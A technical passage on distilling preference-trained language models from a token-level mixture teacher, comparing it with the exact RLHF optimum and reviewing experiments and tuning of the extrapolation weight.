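Z equals 1 wherever the two models agree. Where they disagree, it is below 1 for λ between 0 and 1, and above 1 for λ greater than 1. At λ = 2, the excess over 1 is Σ (π_pref − π_ref)² / π_ref, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The RLHF objective therefore includes a bonus for reaching prefixes where the models disagree when λ is above 1, and a penalty when λ is between 0 and 1, while the distillation loss includes neither.

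Multiplying the teacher's probabilities along a response shows the same gap:

q(y | x) = π_pref(y | x)^λ · π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ) / [ product of Z over the prefixes of y ]

The exact optimum has the same numerator but divides it by a single constant for each prompt. The two distributions match only if the product of the Zs is the same for every response. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states this condition for a closely related construction that derives each token's target from the advantages of the policy that generated the data.

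The condition always holds at λ = 1, where every Z is 1, so Theorem 1 is exact there. But β then equals β₀ and q is the preference-trained model, which is already the best policy for its own implicit reward, so distillation can only copy that model. AlignDistil's final version replaces the reference model in the mixture with a reverse-trained one and always gives the preference-trained model a weight above 1, so the gap remains there too.

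On-policy training doesn't solve the problem, because the target at each prefix is still q.

### A case where the teacher picks the wrong opening

In one example, a response begins with a or b. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the preference-trained model gives a 0.6 and b 0.4. After a, the two models give the same probabilities for every token. Two more tokens follow b, and each can be good or bad. For each of these tokens, the reference model gives both options 0.5, and the preference-trained model gives the good one 0.9.

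At λ = 2, the scores for the opening are 0.6² / 0.5 = 0.72 for a and 0.4² / 0.5 = 0.32 for b, so the teacher picks a with probability 0.69. The response-level optimum also accounts for the choices that follow. The two choices after b each have Z = 0.9² / 0.5 + 0.1² / 0.5 = 1.64, so the responses that begin with b have a total score of 0.32 × 1.64² = 0.86. Those that begin with a still total 0.72, so the optimum picks b with probability 0.54.

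The table compares four policies, with β₀ = 1 and β = 0.5. The last column is the value of the RLHF objective.

| Policy | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of each good token after b | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.53 |
| Preference-trained model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.157 |
| Token-level teacher | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.172 |
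| Response-level optimum | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.229 |

The teacher makes the right choices after b but reaches b too rarely. It improves on the preference-trained model by only a fifth of the possible amount.

The teacher gives b too little probability because the implicit reward is an advantage calculated for the old KL coefficient, β₀. The teacher doubles this advantage without recalculating it for the new coefficient, β, which is half of β₀. Under preference training, the implicit reward is −0.22 for b and 0.18 for a. A policy that starts with b has to pick good tokens afterwards, and each departure from the reference model's even odds incurs a KL penalty. Halving the coefficient reduces these penalties, which raises b's value by 0.49 and its score to 0.27, above a's.

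### The exact recursion

We can compute the exact optimum by working backwards from the end of the response. Let L be the look-ahead term of a prefix, with L = 1 for a finished response. For any other prefix,

L(prefix) = Σ π_pref(token | prefix)^λ · π_ref(token | prefix)^(1−λ) · L(next prefix)

and the exact policy is

π*(token | prefix) = π_pref(token | prefix)^λ · π_ref(token | prefix)^(1−λ) · L(next prefix) / L(prefix)

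The exact policy multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by the look-ahead term L of the prefix that token leads to, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, L is 1.64 with one choice left, 2.69 just after b and 1 just after a. If preference training was perfect, β · log L(prefix) is the change in the prefix's value when the KL coefficient goes from β₀ to β, which is where the 0.49 came from.

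In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a recursion of this kind for a student that learns from several teachers at once. When the student minimises its average reverse KL divergence from the teachers, the best distribution over complete responses is a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' distributions. They suggest treating the reference model as one more teacher, which gives the mixture above for λ between 0 and 1. The algebra is the same for λ above 1, where the reference model's weight is negative.

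The gap between the teacher and the exact policy can grow quickly with length. The table shows the exact policy's probability of b for different numbers of later choices of the same kind. The token-level teacher always gives b the probability in the first row.

| Choices after b | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% | 84% |
| 10 | 21% | 40% | 98% |

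Real models usually disagree much less at each token, but responses are longer. If log Z averages 0.005 more per token in one 400-token response than in another, the difference adds up to 2. The ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is then 7.4 times as high under the exact optimum as under the teacher.

The look-ahead term also affects when a response ends. With λ above 1, L is exactly 1 for a finished response and at least 1 for every unfinished prefix, so at any prefix the exact policy is no more likely than the teacher to end the response, and usually less likely. With λ between 0 and 1, it is no less likely than the teacher to end the response, and usually more likely.

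The exact solution isn't always what a developer would want, either. In the column for λ = 0.5, b loses probability only because the models disagree about what follows it. Over a long response, an opening loses a little probability at every later step where the teachers disagree, and none where they all agree. Di and colleagues show that this can make an incorrect opening more likely than a correct one, even when the mixture ranks complete responses in the same order as an expert teacher.

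### Reasons to leave the look-ahead out

The main reason is that L(prefix) is a sum over every possible continuation, which takes too much computation to evaluate exactly. Even with only two plausible tokens at each position, 100 more tokens allow about 10³⁰ continuations. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) call the exact version infeasible for this reason and use the token-level mixture as an approximate teacher.

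Sampling could replace the full sum. At λ = 2, L(prefix) is the average of π_pref / π_ref for the whole continuation, over continuations sampled from the preference-trained model. A few continuations with very large ratios can dominate this average, so an estimate from a small sample may be far too low. Another option is to train a network to predict L. Zhang shows that optimal values at every prefix would restore the response-level target, but learning them requires training something like PPO's critic, which distillation otherwise doesn't need.

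Song and Zheng describe a method, OPPD, that aims for the exact target in a related problem, making a teacher's distribution over whole responses more sharply peaked. They point out that this differs from sharpening each next-token distribution separately. OPPD extends several partial responses in parallel and reweights them as they grow, but the result is still an approximation when the number of samples is finite.

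Noisy updates are another reason. A policy could learn the exact target without computing L if each token's update also counted the terms of all later tokens. In generalised on-policy distillation, those later terms include log Z, which takes little compute to calculate at any prefix the policy has visited. But counting the later terms brings back much of the noise of a single score per response.

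*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of update for an ordinary fixed teacher. If the per-token signals and gradients are bounded, the worst-case variance grows with the square of the response length when each token gets only its own term, and with the fourth power when it gets the whole response's total. For responses ten times as long, the upper bound is therefore 100 times as high in the first case and 10,000 times as high in the second. These bounds don't show how noisy a typical run is. In a small simulated environment, however, giving later terms more weight increased the variance, and with full weight the policy drifted instead of moving steadily towards its target.

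Song and Zheng report a similar pattern for γOPD, which multiplies later terms by a discount factor. Giving later terms full weight led to much larger gradients, and the policy's choices quickly became less varied. An intermediate discount did better, which suggests that limited look-ahead can help. Song and Zheng also describe a constructed case where the purely local update gives no credit to an early decision whose effects appear only later.

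These results concern a different omission from the one in Theorem 1. *GR-OPD* (2026) splits the gradient of the reverse KL divergence over whole responses into a local term, for the mismatch at the current prefix, and a future term, for the effect of the current token on which prefixes come later. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the version without the future term a "biased low-variance local surrogate". But if the policy is flexible enough to match q everywhere, q minimises both versions, because it makes the mismatch zero at every prefix. Restoring only the future term would not bring back log Z. In the example, AlignDistil's loss would lead to a policy that picks a 69% of the time with or without that term.

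Because the implicit reward contains errors, a token-level teacher that ignores the future may also do less harm than the exact policy. With λ above 1, the exact policy favours openings that lead to disagreement between the two models, whether that disagreement reflects better writing or a side effect of training. Small errors add up over hundreds of tokens in L, whereas the teacher uses only the two models' probabilities at the current prefix. The experiments described here don't directly test whether the teacher does less harm, because none of them compares it with the exact optimum.

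### Evidence from mixing models while they write

A year before AlignDistil, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same mixture when generating text, to try different KL coefficients without retraining a model for each one. Its method, DeRa, runs the reference model and one aligned model side by side, mixes their logits at every token and samples from the result. This roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

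They prove that, for complete responses, the optimal policy at every KL coefficient is a mixture of the same two models. They state that the token-by-token version is an approximation, and they compare it experimentally with models they retrained at the corresponding coefficient, β₀/λ.

In a simple test, a small T5 model learned to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar length distributions. In a more realistic test, a larger T5 model summarised Reddit posts, with λ ranging from 0.5 to 10. Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the win rates of DeRa and the retrained models were generally close, even when λ was above 1.

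Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary that people preferred. DeRa and the retrained models scored similarly for small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew, and they write in the appendix that above 1 the mixture "fails to be a good approximator". The two findings are compatible, since a judge can rate two models equally highly even if they assign quite different probabilities to the same text.

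Liu and colleagues also used DeRa to predict how a larger KL coefficient would affect Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β₀ = 0.1. The mixtures suggested that λ = 0.5, which doubles the coefficient, would barely lower the model's MT-Bench score. When they retrained the model at that coefficient, it scored 7.23, compared with the original's 7.37.

This is good evidence that developers can use the mixture instead of retraining to find a sensible KL coefficient. It is weaker evidence for the equivalence claimed in Theorem 1, because the retrained models were only approximate solutions and summaries are short, so differences in log Z add up over few tokens.

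Zhu and colleagues tested the mixture as a distillation teacher on much longer responses. Their reference model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the second model was DeepScaleR, a version that further reinforcement learning had made more accurate and less wordy. They trained the reference model for 200 steps to match the mixture on stored solutions. With λ = 0.5, its responses to three sets of mathematics problems became 17% shorter, about half of DeepScaleR's 34% reduction. Its accuracy on the largest set rose from 80.2% to 83.7%, compared with 85.2% for DeepScaleR. In Yang and colleagues' tests, accuracy and response length were also between those of the two models being mixed, and both rose steadily as λ went from 0 to 1. The token-level teacher therefore moves behaviour in the intended direction even over thousands of tokens, but intermediate results don't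 show that the policy is the best one for the new KL coefficient.

Developers can estimate the gap for their own models with little extra computation, because the two sets of logits that produce the teacher also give log Z at each prefix. They can sample several responses to the same prompt from the teacher, add up log Z over each one and compare the totals. If the totals are nearly equal, the teacher is close to the response-level optimum on those samples. If they differ by 2 or more, the exact optimum would reweight those responses by a factor of at least seven relative to each other, and it would be wrong to describe the distillation as equivalent to RLHF. A small sample can miss rare responses with very large totals, so close agreement is weaker evidence than a clear difference.

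## Choosing how far the teacher goes beyond the preference-trained model

The mixing weight λ sets how strong the teacher is. When λ is between 0 and 1, the teacher interpolates between the reference model and the preference-trained model, and when λ is above 1, it extrapolates beyond the preference-trained model.

A student that matches its teacher perfectly can get a higher average implicit reward than the preference-trained model only if the teacher extrapolates, with λ above 1. At any prefix, the teacher's average implicit reward rises with λ, because the slope is the variance of the log-ratio, which is never negative. An interpolating teacher, with λ below 1, can still produce better text if preference training changed the model too much, but only by undoing part of that training.

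Extrapolation also magnifies mistakes. Suppose preference training accidentally raised the probability of an unsuitable word from 0.1% to 1%, at a prefix where one other word has all the remaining probability. The teacher gives the unsuitable word 1.8% at λ = 1.25, 9% at λ = 2 and 51% at λ = 3. The formula amplifies accidental rises in probability as well as those that reflect quality, so the best λ depends on how many of the rises are accidents.

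### The contrastive teacher

AlignDistil's final version extrapolates away from a reverse-trained model, because the contrastive reward ranked responses slightly more accurately than the plain implicit reward. Zhang and colleagues also change the KL penalty so that it measures drift from the preference-trained model instead of the initial one. Only two frozen models then have to run during training, and the teacher becomes

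teacher logits = z_pref + w · (z_pref − z_reverse)

where w is β₀/β. At w = 0 the teacher is the preference-trained model, so w = 0 plays the part that λ = 1 played before, and every positive w extrapolates.

A given w usually moves the teacher further than the same increase in λ. If reverse training moved the logits exactly as far as normal training, but in the opposite direction, z_pref − z_reverse would be twice z_pref − z_ref. Then w = 1 would match λ = 3 in the original mixture, and w = 2 would match λ = 5. Real models aren't exact mirror images, but a weight that suits one comparison model still can't be carried over to another.

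### A sweep of constant weights

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with five constant values of w on stored responses, so that every run used the same text. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives KL divergence from the preference-trained model, and the last row shows results for the adaptive weight described below.

| Weight w | KL divergence | Average length | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
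|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.16 | 2,332 | 18.40 |
| 1.2 | 13.95 | 2,481 | 18.33 |
| 1.5 | 20.71 | 2,973 | 19.49 |
| 1.8 | 28.55 | 3,644 | 21.87 |
| 2.0 | 34.52 | 4,434 | 25.17 |
| Adaptive | 22.95 | 2,424 | 21.16 |

The preference-trained model had a win rate of 14.35%, lower than the win rate at every weight. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so those in the first three rows are indistinguishable. The clear gains come at weights of 1.8 and 2.0, where responses are also much longer.

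Zhang and colleagues conclude that small weights under-optimise the policy and large ones over-optimise it. The win rate was still rising at the largest weight they tried, so their evidence for over-optimisation is the response length and the KL divergence. AlpacaEval's statistical correction for length may not remove all of the judge's bias toward long answers when the answers have nearly doubled in length. But the sweep doesn't show that quality fell, or where it would start to fall. It also has no run between w = 0 and w = 1, so it can't separate the benefit of extrapolating from that of an extra round of training.

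The KL column also partly reflects response length. If it is a total over each response, as the size of its values suggests, longer responses account for about half of its growth, because the total rose by a factor of 3.4 while the divergence per unit of text rose by a factor of 1.8.

Lowering the KL coefficient in preference training is simpler than building a teacher that goes beyond the preference-trained model, and in theory it has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tried DPO with a coefficient of 0.01. On the older Qwen2-1.5B, this raised the win rate from 6.4% to 10.7%, compared with 12.9% for on-policy AlignDistil. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the win rate stayed at 14.1%.

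### A separate weight for each token

A constant weight may be too strong at some tokens and too weak at others. AlignDistil therefore replaces w with a weight α that depends on how much the two models disagree at the current prefix:

α = r · ½ Σ | π_pref(token | prefix) − π_reverse(token | prefix) | + 0.001

Half of the sum over the vocabulary is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the models agree and 1 when they give probability to entirely different tokens. The setting r limits the weight, and the 0.001 keeps the weight above zero. If the preference-trained model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reverse-trained model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. With r = 2, the weight is 0.401.

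Zhang and colleagues reason that a position where the two models differ widely probably matters more to the reward, so the student should learn from a stronger teacher there. They don't mention a second advantage of the formula, which is that a rare token adds little to the total variation distance, even when its probability changes by a large factor. If the reverse-trained model gives the unsuitable word 0.1% and the preference-trained model gives it 1%, the distance is 0.009. With r = 2, the teacher gives the word about 1%, whereas a constant w of 2 would raise it to 51%.

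The adaptive weight also changes the loss. Since w stands for β₀/β, a weight of α implies a KL coefficient of β₀/α at that token, and AlignDistil multiplies the token's distillation loss by this coefficient. (The printed formula puts the coefficient outside the sum over tokens, but it varies by token and must belong inside.) Leaving out a constant, the quantity that the student minimises on average at each prefix is

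(β₀/α) · [ log π − log π_pref ] − β₀ · [ log π_pref − log π_reverse ]

The second part is the reward term, which doesn't contain α. The adaptive weight changes only the first part, which keeps the student close to the preference-trained model. Where the two models agree completely, α is 0.001 and the first part has a strength of 1,000 β₀. In the three-token example, its strength is about 2.5 β₀. In effect, the method keeps the student very close to the preference-trained model wherever preference training made no difference, and lets it move further away elsewhere.

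The adaptive weight reached a win rate of 21.2% at an average length of 2,424. The constant weight with the most similar length, 1.2, reached 18.3%, so the adaptive weight seems to improve quality without the extra length. The advantage is smaller at equal KL divergence. Interpolating between the constant-weight runs at 1.5 and 1.8 gives about 20.2% at the adaptive run's divergence, which is a point lower and well within the error. A constant weight of 2.0 had a win rate four points higher than the adaptive weight's.

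This comparison doesn't show which part of the method helped, because the adaptive run changed both the teacher and the weight of each token in the loss. A run with the adaptive teacher and equal loss weights would separate the two effects. The comparison also covers only one small model and one benchmark.

### Evidence from mathematics and programming

More recent tests of extrapolation use problems with checkable answers, where a response gets no reward for length alone. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two teachers from Qwen3-4B, one on mathematics and one on programming. They then distilled each teacher back into the original model, which also served as the reference model. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

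| Task | Original model | Teacher | Student, λ = 1 | Student, λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Programming | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics, longer-trained teacher | 15.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Programming, longer-trained teacher | 52.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 |

With the first pair of teachers, the extrapolating student beat its teacher on all seven benchmarks. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so the teacher's lack of training does not fully explain the student's lead. But the gain almost disappeared with the longer-trained mathematics teacher, which the student beat on only two of four benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also chose the value 1.25 using the same benchmarks, which slightly inflates the results in the first two rows.

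Raising λ further, to 1.5, could make training unstable and reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student starts to exploit tokens whose log-ratios are inflated by bias, much like the unsuitable word above. Responses also kept getting longer as λ rose, which they attribute to the implicit reward's length bias.

The reference model matters only when λ differs from 1, because at λ = 1 it cancels out. When the teacher is larger than the student, the reference can be either the student's starting point or the teacher's. The log-ratio between the teacher and the student's starting point mixes what the teacher learned in training with every other difference between a large model and a small one. Using the teacher's starting point as the reference avoids this.

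Raising λ from 1 to 1.25 helped even with the noisier reference model, the student's starting point. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 25.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 42.6% to 45.3% for a 4-billion-parameter one. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, using the teacher's starting point as the reference instead improved results further on both mathematics and programming. However, developers need access to that earlier checkpoint and have to run it during training. For a preference-trained model, the equivalent is the exact checkpoint from which preference training began.

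### Extrapolation that fell below its teacher

Li and colleagues got much worse results from the same method. They compared it with their own method, RIDE, which extrapolates a model's internal representations instead of its token probabilities. All four teachers were trained from the student's starting model with reinforcement learning, and both methods used a weight of 1.25. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

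| Starting model | Before training | Teacher | Probabilities, λ = 1 | Probabilities, λ = 1.25 | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

Extrapolating probabilities left the student below its teacher on every pair. Li and colleagues explain this by sampling noise. In this kind of training, the signal at each position comes from the single token that the student happened to pick. Let ℓ be the log of the student's probability for that token over the teacher's, and ρ the log of the teacher's over the reference model's. They prove that, at a fixed prefix, the variance of the signal is

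Var[ℓ] + (λ − 1)² · Var[ρ] − 2(λ − 1) · Cov[ℓ, ρ]

The middle term grows with the square of λ − 1, and it doesn't vanish when the student matches the teacher. In their measurements on the first pair, the total variance was 2.8 times as high at λ = 1.5 as at λ = 1, and 12.6 times as high at λ = 2.

The proof is correct but explains less than claimed. A student trained with λ above 1 is supposed to match the extrapolated teacher, and once it does, ℓ equals (λ − 1) · ρ plus a constant. The three terms then cancel, and the variance is zero. The variance therefore partly measures how far the student still is from that teacher. The fitted curve also gives a slightly lower variance at λ = 1.25 than at λ = 1 (0.0086 against 0.0096), with the minimum at about 1.14, yet accuracy was three points lower at 1.25. Noise at the end of training can't account for that drop, though noise may have been greater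 earlier.

The argument also applies only to updates based on sampled tokens. AlignDistil computes the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, so the choice of next token adds no noise at a given prefix, for any value of w.

Ordinary distillation of probabilities (λ = 1) made the student worse than it was before training on three of the four pairs, and on Llama it scored lower than extrapolation. These results suggest that something in the set-up was harming this kind of training even without extrapolation.

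RIDE trains the student's internal state at every layer to match the teacher's state plus 0.25 times the difference between the teacher's state and the reference model's. Li and colleagues argue that the output layer shrinks most of the change that reinforcement learning made. The 512 directions it transmits most weakly accounted for 80% of the change in the last layer's state, but only 30% of the resulting change in the logits. RIDE was the only method with an average above the teacher's on all four pairs, although on three of them the margin was within one standard deviation across training runs. On the first pair, extrapolating in the true direction gave 56.4%, compared with 55.0% for the same distance in a random direction and 54.5% for no extrapolation. The direction therefore seems to matter, but the gain over no extrapolation is under two points. RIDE requires all the models to share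 an architecture, which a preference-trained model and its starting point do.

### Fixing the distance instead of the weight

A fixed λ moves the teacher further at prefixes where the two models differ more. In *D²-OPD*, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) choose the direction first and then limit the distance. At each prefix, they search for the largest permitted step that keeps the KL divergence between the new teacher and the original one within a bound ε, usually 1. A second setting caps the step itself, but its usual value is loose and would allow λ to reach 20 with a single reference model.

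The direction combines the teacher's difference from its own starting point with its difference from the student's starting point, giving more weight to the smaller difference. When the teacher and the student share a starting point, as in AlignDistil's first version, the two differences are the same and only the limit on distance is new.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics, with students that had received no training as assistants.

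| Teacher and student | Teacher | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | D²-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to 4B | 77.8 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B to 1.7B | 34.7 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-30B to 8B | 78.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 |

On the first pair, switching off extrapolation lowered the score of D²-OPD from 47.2% to 34.2%, the largest drop from removing any component. Removing the bound lowered it to 43.3%. Removing both limits, which lets the teacher put nearly all its probability on one token, lowered it to 42.7%, still above every competing method. Extreme extrapolation evidently doesn't always ruin performance. These runs may have avoided a larger drop because the teacher could choose only among its own 16 most likely tokens, and because the student learned from exact sums over those tokens using forward KL.

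The evidence for the bound itself is weaker. On the third pair, the score rose from 43.2% to 48.5% as the bound was loosened from 1 to 16, though each figure in these tests comes from a single training run. A bound of 1 is also permissive, since it would let the teacher raise the unsuitable word's probability from 1% to 36%.

### Why the results conflict

Raising λ from 1 to 1.25 helped in all of Yang and colleagues' experiments and on two of Fang and colleagues' three pairs, but hurt on three of Li and colleagues' four pairs. The methods were nearly identical, so differences in the training set-ups probably explain the mixed results.

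Batch size is the most likely reason for the poor results of Li and colleagues. They updated the student 500 times, using 16 responses per update. Yang and colleagues used the same peak learning rate but made 50 updates with 1,024 responses per update. Yang and colleagues report that batches with more prompts made training smoother and that further updates could make the student worse. This would also explain why ordinary distillation failed in the smaller-batch experiments, and why the extrapolating run on R1-Distill peaked within 150 steps and then declined. Nobody has yet repeated one set-up with the other's batch size.

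Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that extrapolation does the most damage when the teacher has barely improved on its starting point, because the log-ratios then contain little signal. Their Qwen3-4B teacher had gained under 3 points, while Yang and colleagues' mathematics teacher had gained over 30. However, extrapolation did much less damage on Phi-4-mini, whose teacher had also gained under 3 points.

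The reference model may explain the failure on Fang and colleagues' third pair. They had no access to the 30-billion-parameter teacher's starting point, so they used the student's instead. Yang and colleagues did the same with the same teacher, and extrapolation helped, but their students had already learned to act as assistants, whereas Fang and colleagues started from a raw text predictor. With a raw text predictor as the reference, the log-ratio also includes every difference between an assistant and a text predictor, and extrapolation exaggerates them all. The two studies also set different length limits for training responses, 16,384 tokens against 4,096.

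None of the 2026 experiments used a preference-trained teacher, so their best value of 1.25 shouldn't be applied to one. In AlignDistil, the win rate was still rising at w = 2, which goes eight times as far as 1.25 does, measured in multiples of the difference between the two models. A brief round of preference training changes a model's probabilities much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do, so reaching the same KL divergence takes a larger weight.

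### A tuning procedure

The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, since no experiment has established the best ones.

1. Train a student at λ = 1, or w = 0, first. It should roughly match the preference-trained model. If it doesn't, change the batch size, learning rate or number of updates before trying to extrapolate.

2. Convert weights into distances. Take a few hundred responses from the preference-trained model, compute the teacher at a range of weights, and record its KL divergence from the preference-trained model at each prefix. Look at the largest values as well as the average, and at how much probability the teacher gives to tokens that the preference-trained model considered less than 1% likely. This needs no training. Choose four or five weights whose average divergence roughly doubles each time, and generate some text directly from each mixture to rule out any that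 already write badly.

3. Train one student per weight with the same prompts and number of updates. Log its quality on held-out prompts, using a checker or judge that played no part in the preference training. Also log average length, the share of responses that reach the length limit, the share in the required format, and the KL divergence both per token and per response. The implicit reward is worth logging but can't choose the weight, because extrapolation is designed to raise it.

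4. End a run when held-out quality has fallen at two checks in a row, and keep the best earlier checkpoint. A rising implicit reward is not a reason to continue. Repetitive text is a reason to stop at once.

5. Stop raising the weight when quality falls, or when responses become longer than users would accept. Don't stop at the first flat stretch. In AlignDistil's sweep, going from 1.0 to 1.5 added 27% to the length for a gain within the margin of error, and the large gain came later.

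6. If length or rare tokens are what limit the best constant weight, try an adaptive weight or a bound. A simple bound is to clip the log-ratio before multiplying it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, clip theirs to between −5 and 5 and multiply it by 0.2, so no token's weight changes by more than a factor of 2.7 before normalisation. They also apply the extrapolated teacher only where the original teacher is undecided. Compare any such variant with a constant-weight run of similar length or KL divergence, then repeat the best two settings with new random seeds and test them on prompts that played no part in the tuning.

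## Running the distillation

After choosing a mixing weight, the developer runs distillation as a training loop that updates only the student. The steps below follow AlignDistil.

1. Train the preference model by running DPO on the preference pairs, starting from the initial checkpoint. If the teacher needs a reverse-trained model, train that from the same checkpoint too. Freeze the results.

2. Copy the initial checkpoint to serve as the student.

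3. Take a batch of prompts. Let the student write a response to each one, or load stored responses.

4. Run both frozen models on each prompt and response. The text is already complete, so one forward pass through each model gives its logits at every prefix.

5. Mix the two sets of logits at each prefix and apply the softmax function to get the teacher distribution. Treat it as a constant.

6. Run the student on the same text and compute the reverse KL divergence from the teacher at every response token. Multiply each divergence by the KL coefficient for that token, then average over the response and over the batch.

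7. Compute the gradient of this loss, update the student and return to step 3.

With the plain implicit reward, the second frozen model is the initial checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues trained once on each of the roughly 63,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, in batches of 128, for about 490 updates. They used a learning rate of one millionth and eight A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each.

The derivation adds up the divergences in a response, but the loss in step 6 averages them, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response.

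### Fresh or stored responses

The choice in step 3 determines whether the distillation is on-policy or off-policy. Zhang and colleagues ran both versions, using UltraFeedback's preferred responses as the stored text. In the table, Arena-Hard is a set of 500 technical questions, and its win rate includes a correction for writing style.

| Measure | Qwen2-1.5B, fresh | Qwen2-1.5B, stored | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fresh | Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored |
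|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | 12.9 | 11.8 | 19.5 | 21.2 |
| MT-Bench score | 6.45 | 6.25 | 7.31 | 7.07 |
| Arena-Hard win rate (%) | 6.7 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 21.8 |

Fresh responses did better in five of the six comparisons, but the gaps are small. Both AlpacaEval gaps are within the margin of error, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions. In a separate test on summaries of Reddit posts, both versions started from a model already fine-tuned on such summaries and beat its summaries about equally often (92.5% with fresh responses, 92.8% with stored ones).

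Zhang and colleagues suggest that stored responses do well because they come from the dataset used to train the two DPO models, whereas the student's own responses are unlike the text those models were trained on. This explanation fits the earlier finding that the implicit reward is less accurate when a different model writes the responses. It doesn't explain why fresh responses did better on Qwen2-1.5B, but the teachers in that comparison also differed, with the adaptive weight capped at 20 for fresh responses and 10 for stored ones. Both Qwen2.5 runs used a cap of 15.

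The advantage of fresh responses is clearer in experiments on mathematics. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, starts with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 stored solutions. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates, using 77,000 prompts. The company estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70% with stored solutions would have taken about 2 million prompts. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three set-ups in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*. Further fine-tuning on stored teacher solutions lowered average accuracy by 6 to 7 points in all three, while on-policy distillation raised it by 5.4 and 3.4 points in two and lowered it by 1.7 points in the third.

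In both studies, the student learned from the tokens in the stored solutions, without a teacher's probabilities for other tokens. The version of AlignDistil that trains on stored responses uses the full teacher distribution, so it better isolates the effect of where the prefixes come from. Its student also starts close to its teacher and writes shorter responses, so early mistakes have less chance to compound.

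Stored text has a clear advantage when the student has to learn something new. In the experiments in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher had information that the student lacked, and on-policy distillation with reverse KL did worse than every method that used a fixed set of texts. A student rarely writes a fact it doesn't know, so its own responses give it little chance to learn that fact. This probably matters less for preference training, which mostly shifts probability among words that the student already uses.

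A compromise is to generate all the responses once with the initial student, run the frozen models on them once and store the results. Song and Zheng describe one such method, Semi-OPD, which recomputes only the student's probabilities during training. It beat distillation on fresh responses for most of the teacher–student pairs tested on mathematics. Stored responses are therefore a sensible first choice for a small preference-trained model, and fresh ones are worth trying if the student's own text drifts away from the stored text.

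### How much of the teacher distribution to use

AlignDistil compares the student and the teacher over the whole vocabulary at every prefix. A top-k loss compares them over a short list of likely tokens, and a sampled-token loss uses only the token that appears in the response. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampled-token loss as the most widely adopted of the three.

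Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the student has just picked "Sydney" after "The capital is". The last three columns show how much a small update changes each logit, up to a common scale. The top-two loss keeps only the teacher's two most likely tokens and rescales each model's probabilities for those two so that they sum to one.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Full vocabulary | Top two | Sampled token |
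|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| Melbourne | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.33 | +0.47 | +0.18 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.09 |

The sampled-token update lowers "Sydney" but raises "Melbourne" more than "Canberra", although the teacher considers "Melbourne" a poor choice too. The score for "Sydney" is log(0.10 / 0.60), or −1.79. Jia and colleagues show that an update with score A changes the logits in proportion to

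A · (1 − π) for the sampled token

−A · π for every other token

where π is the student's probability for the token in question. When A is negative, the other tokens rise in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. The teacher's probabilities for those tokens appear nowhere in the calculation, so a negative score can't favour the right replacement.

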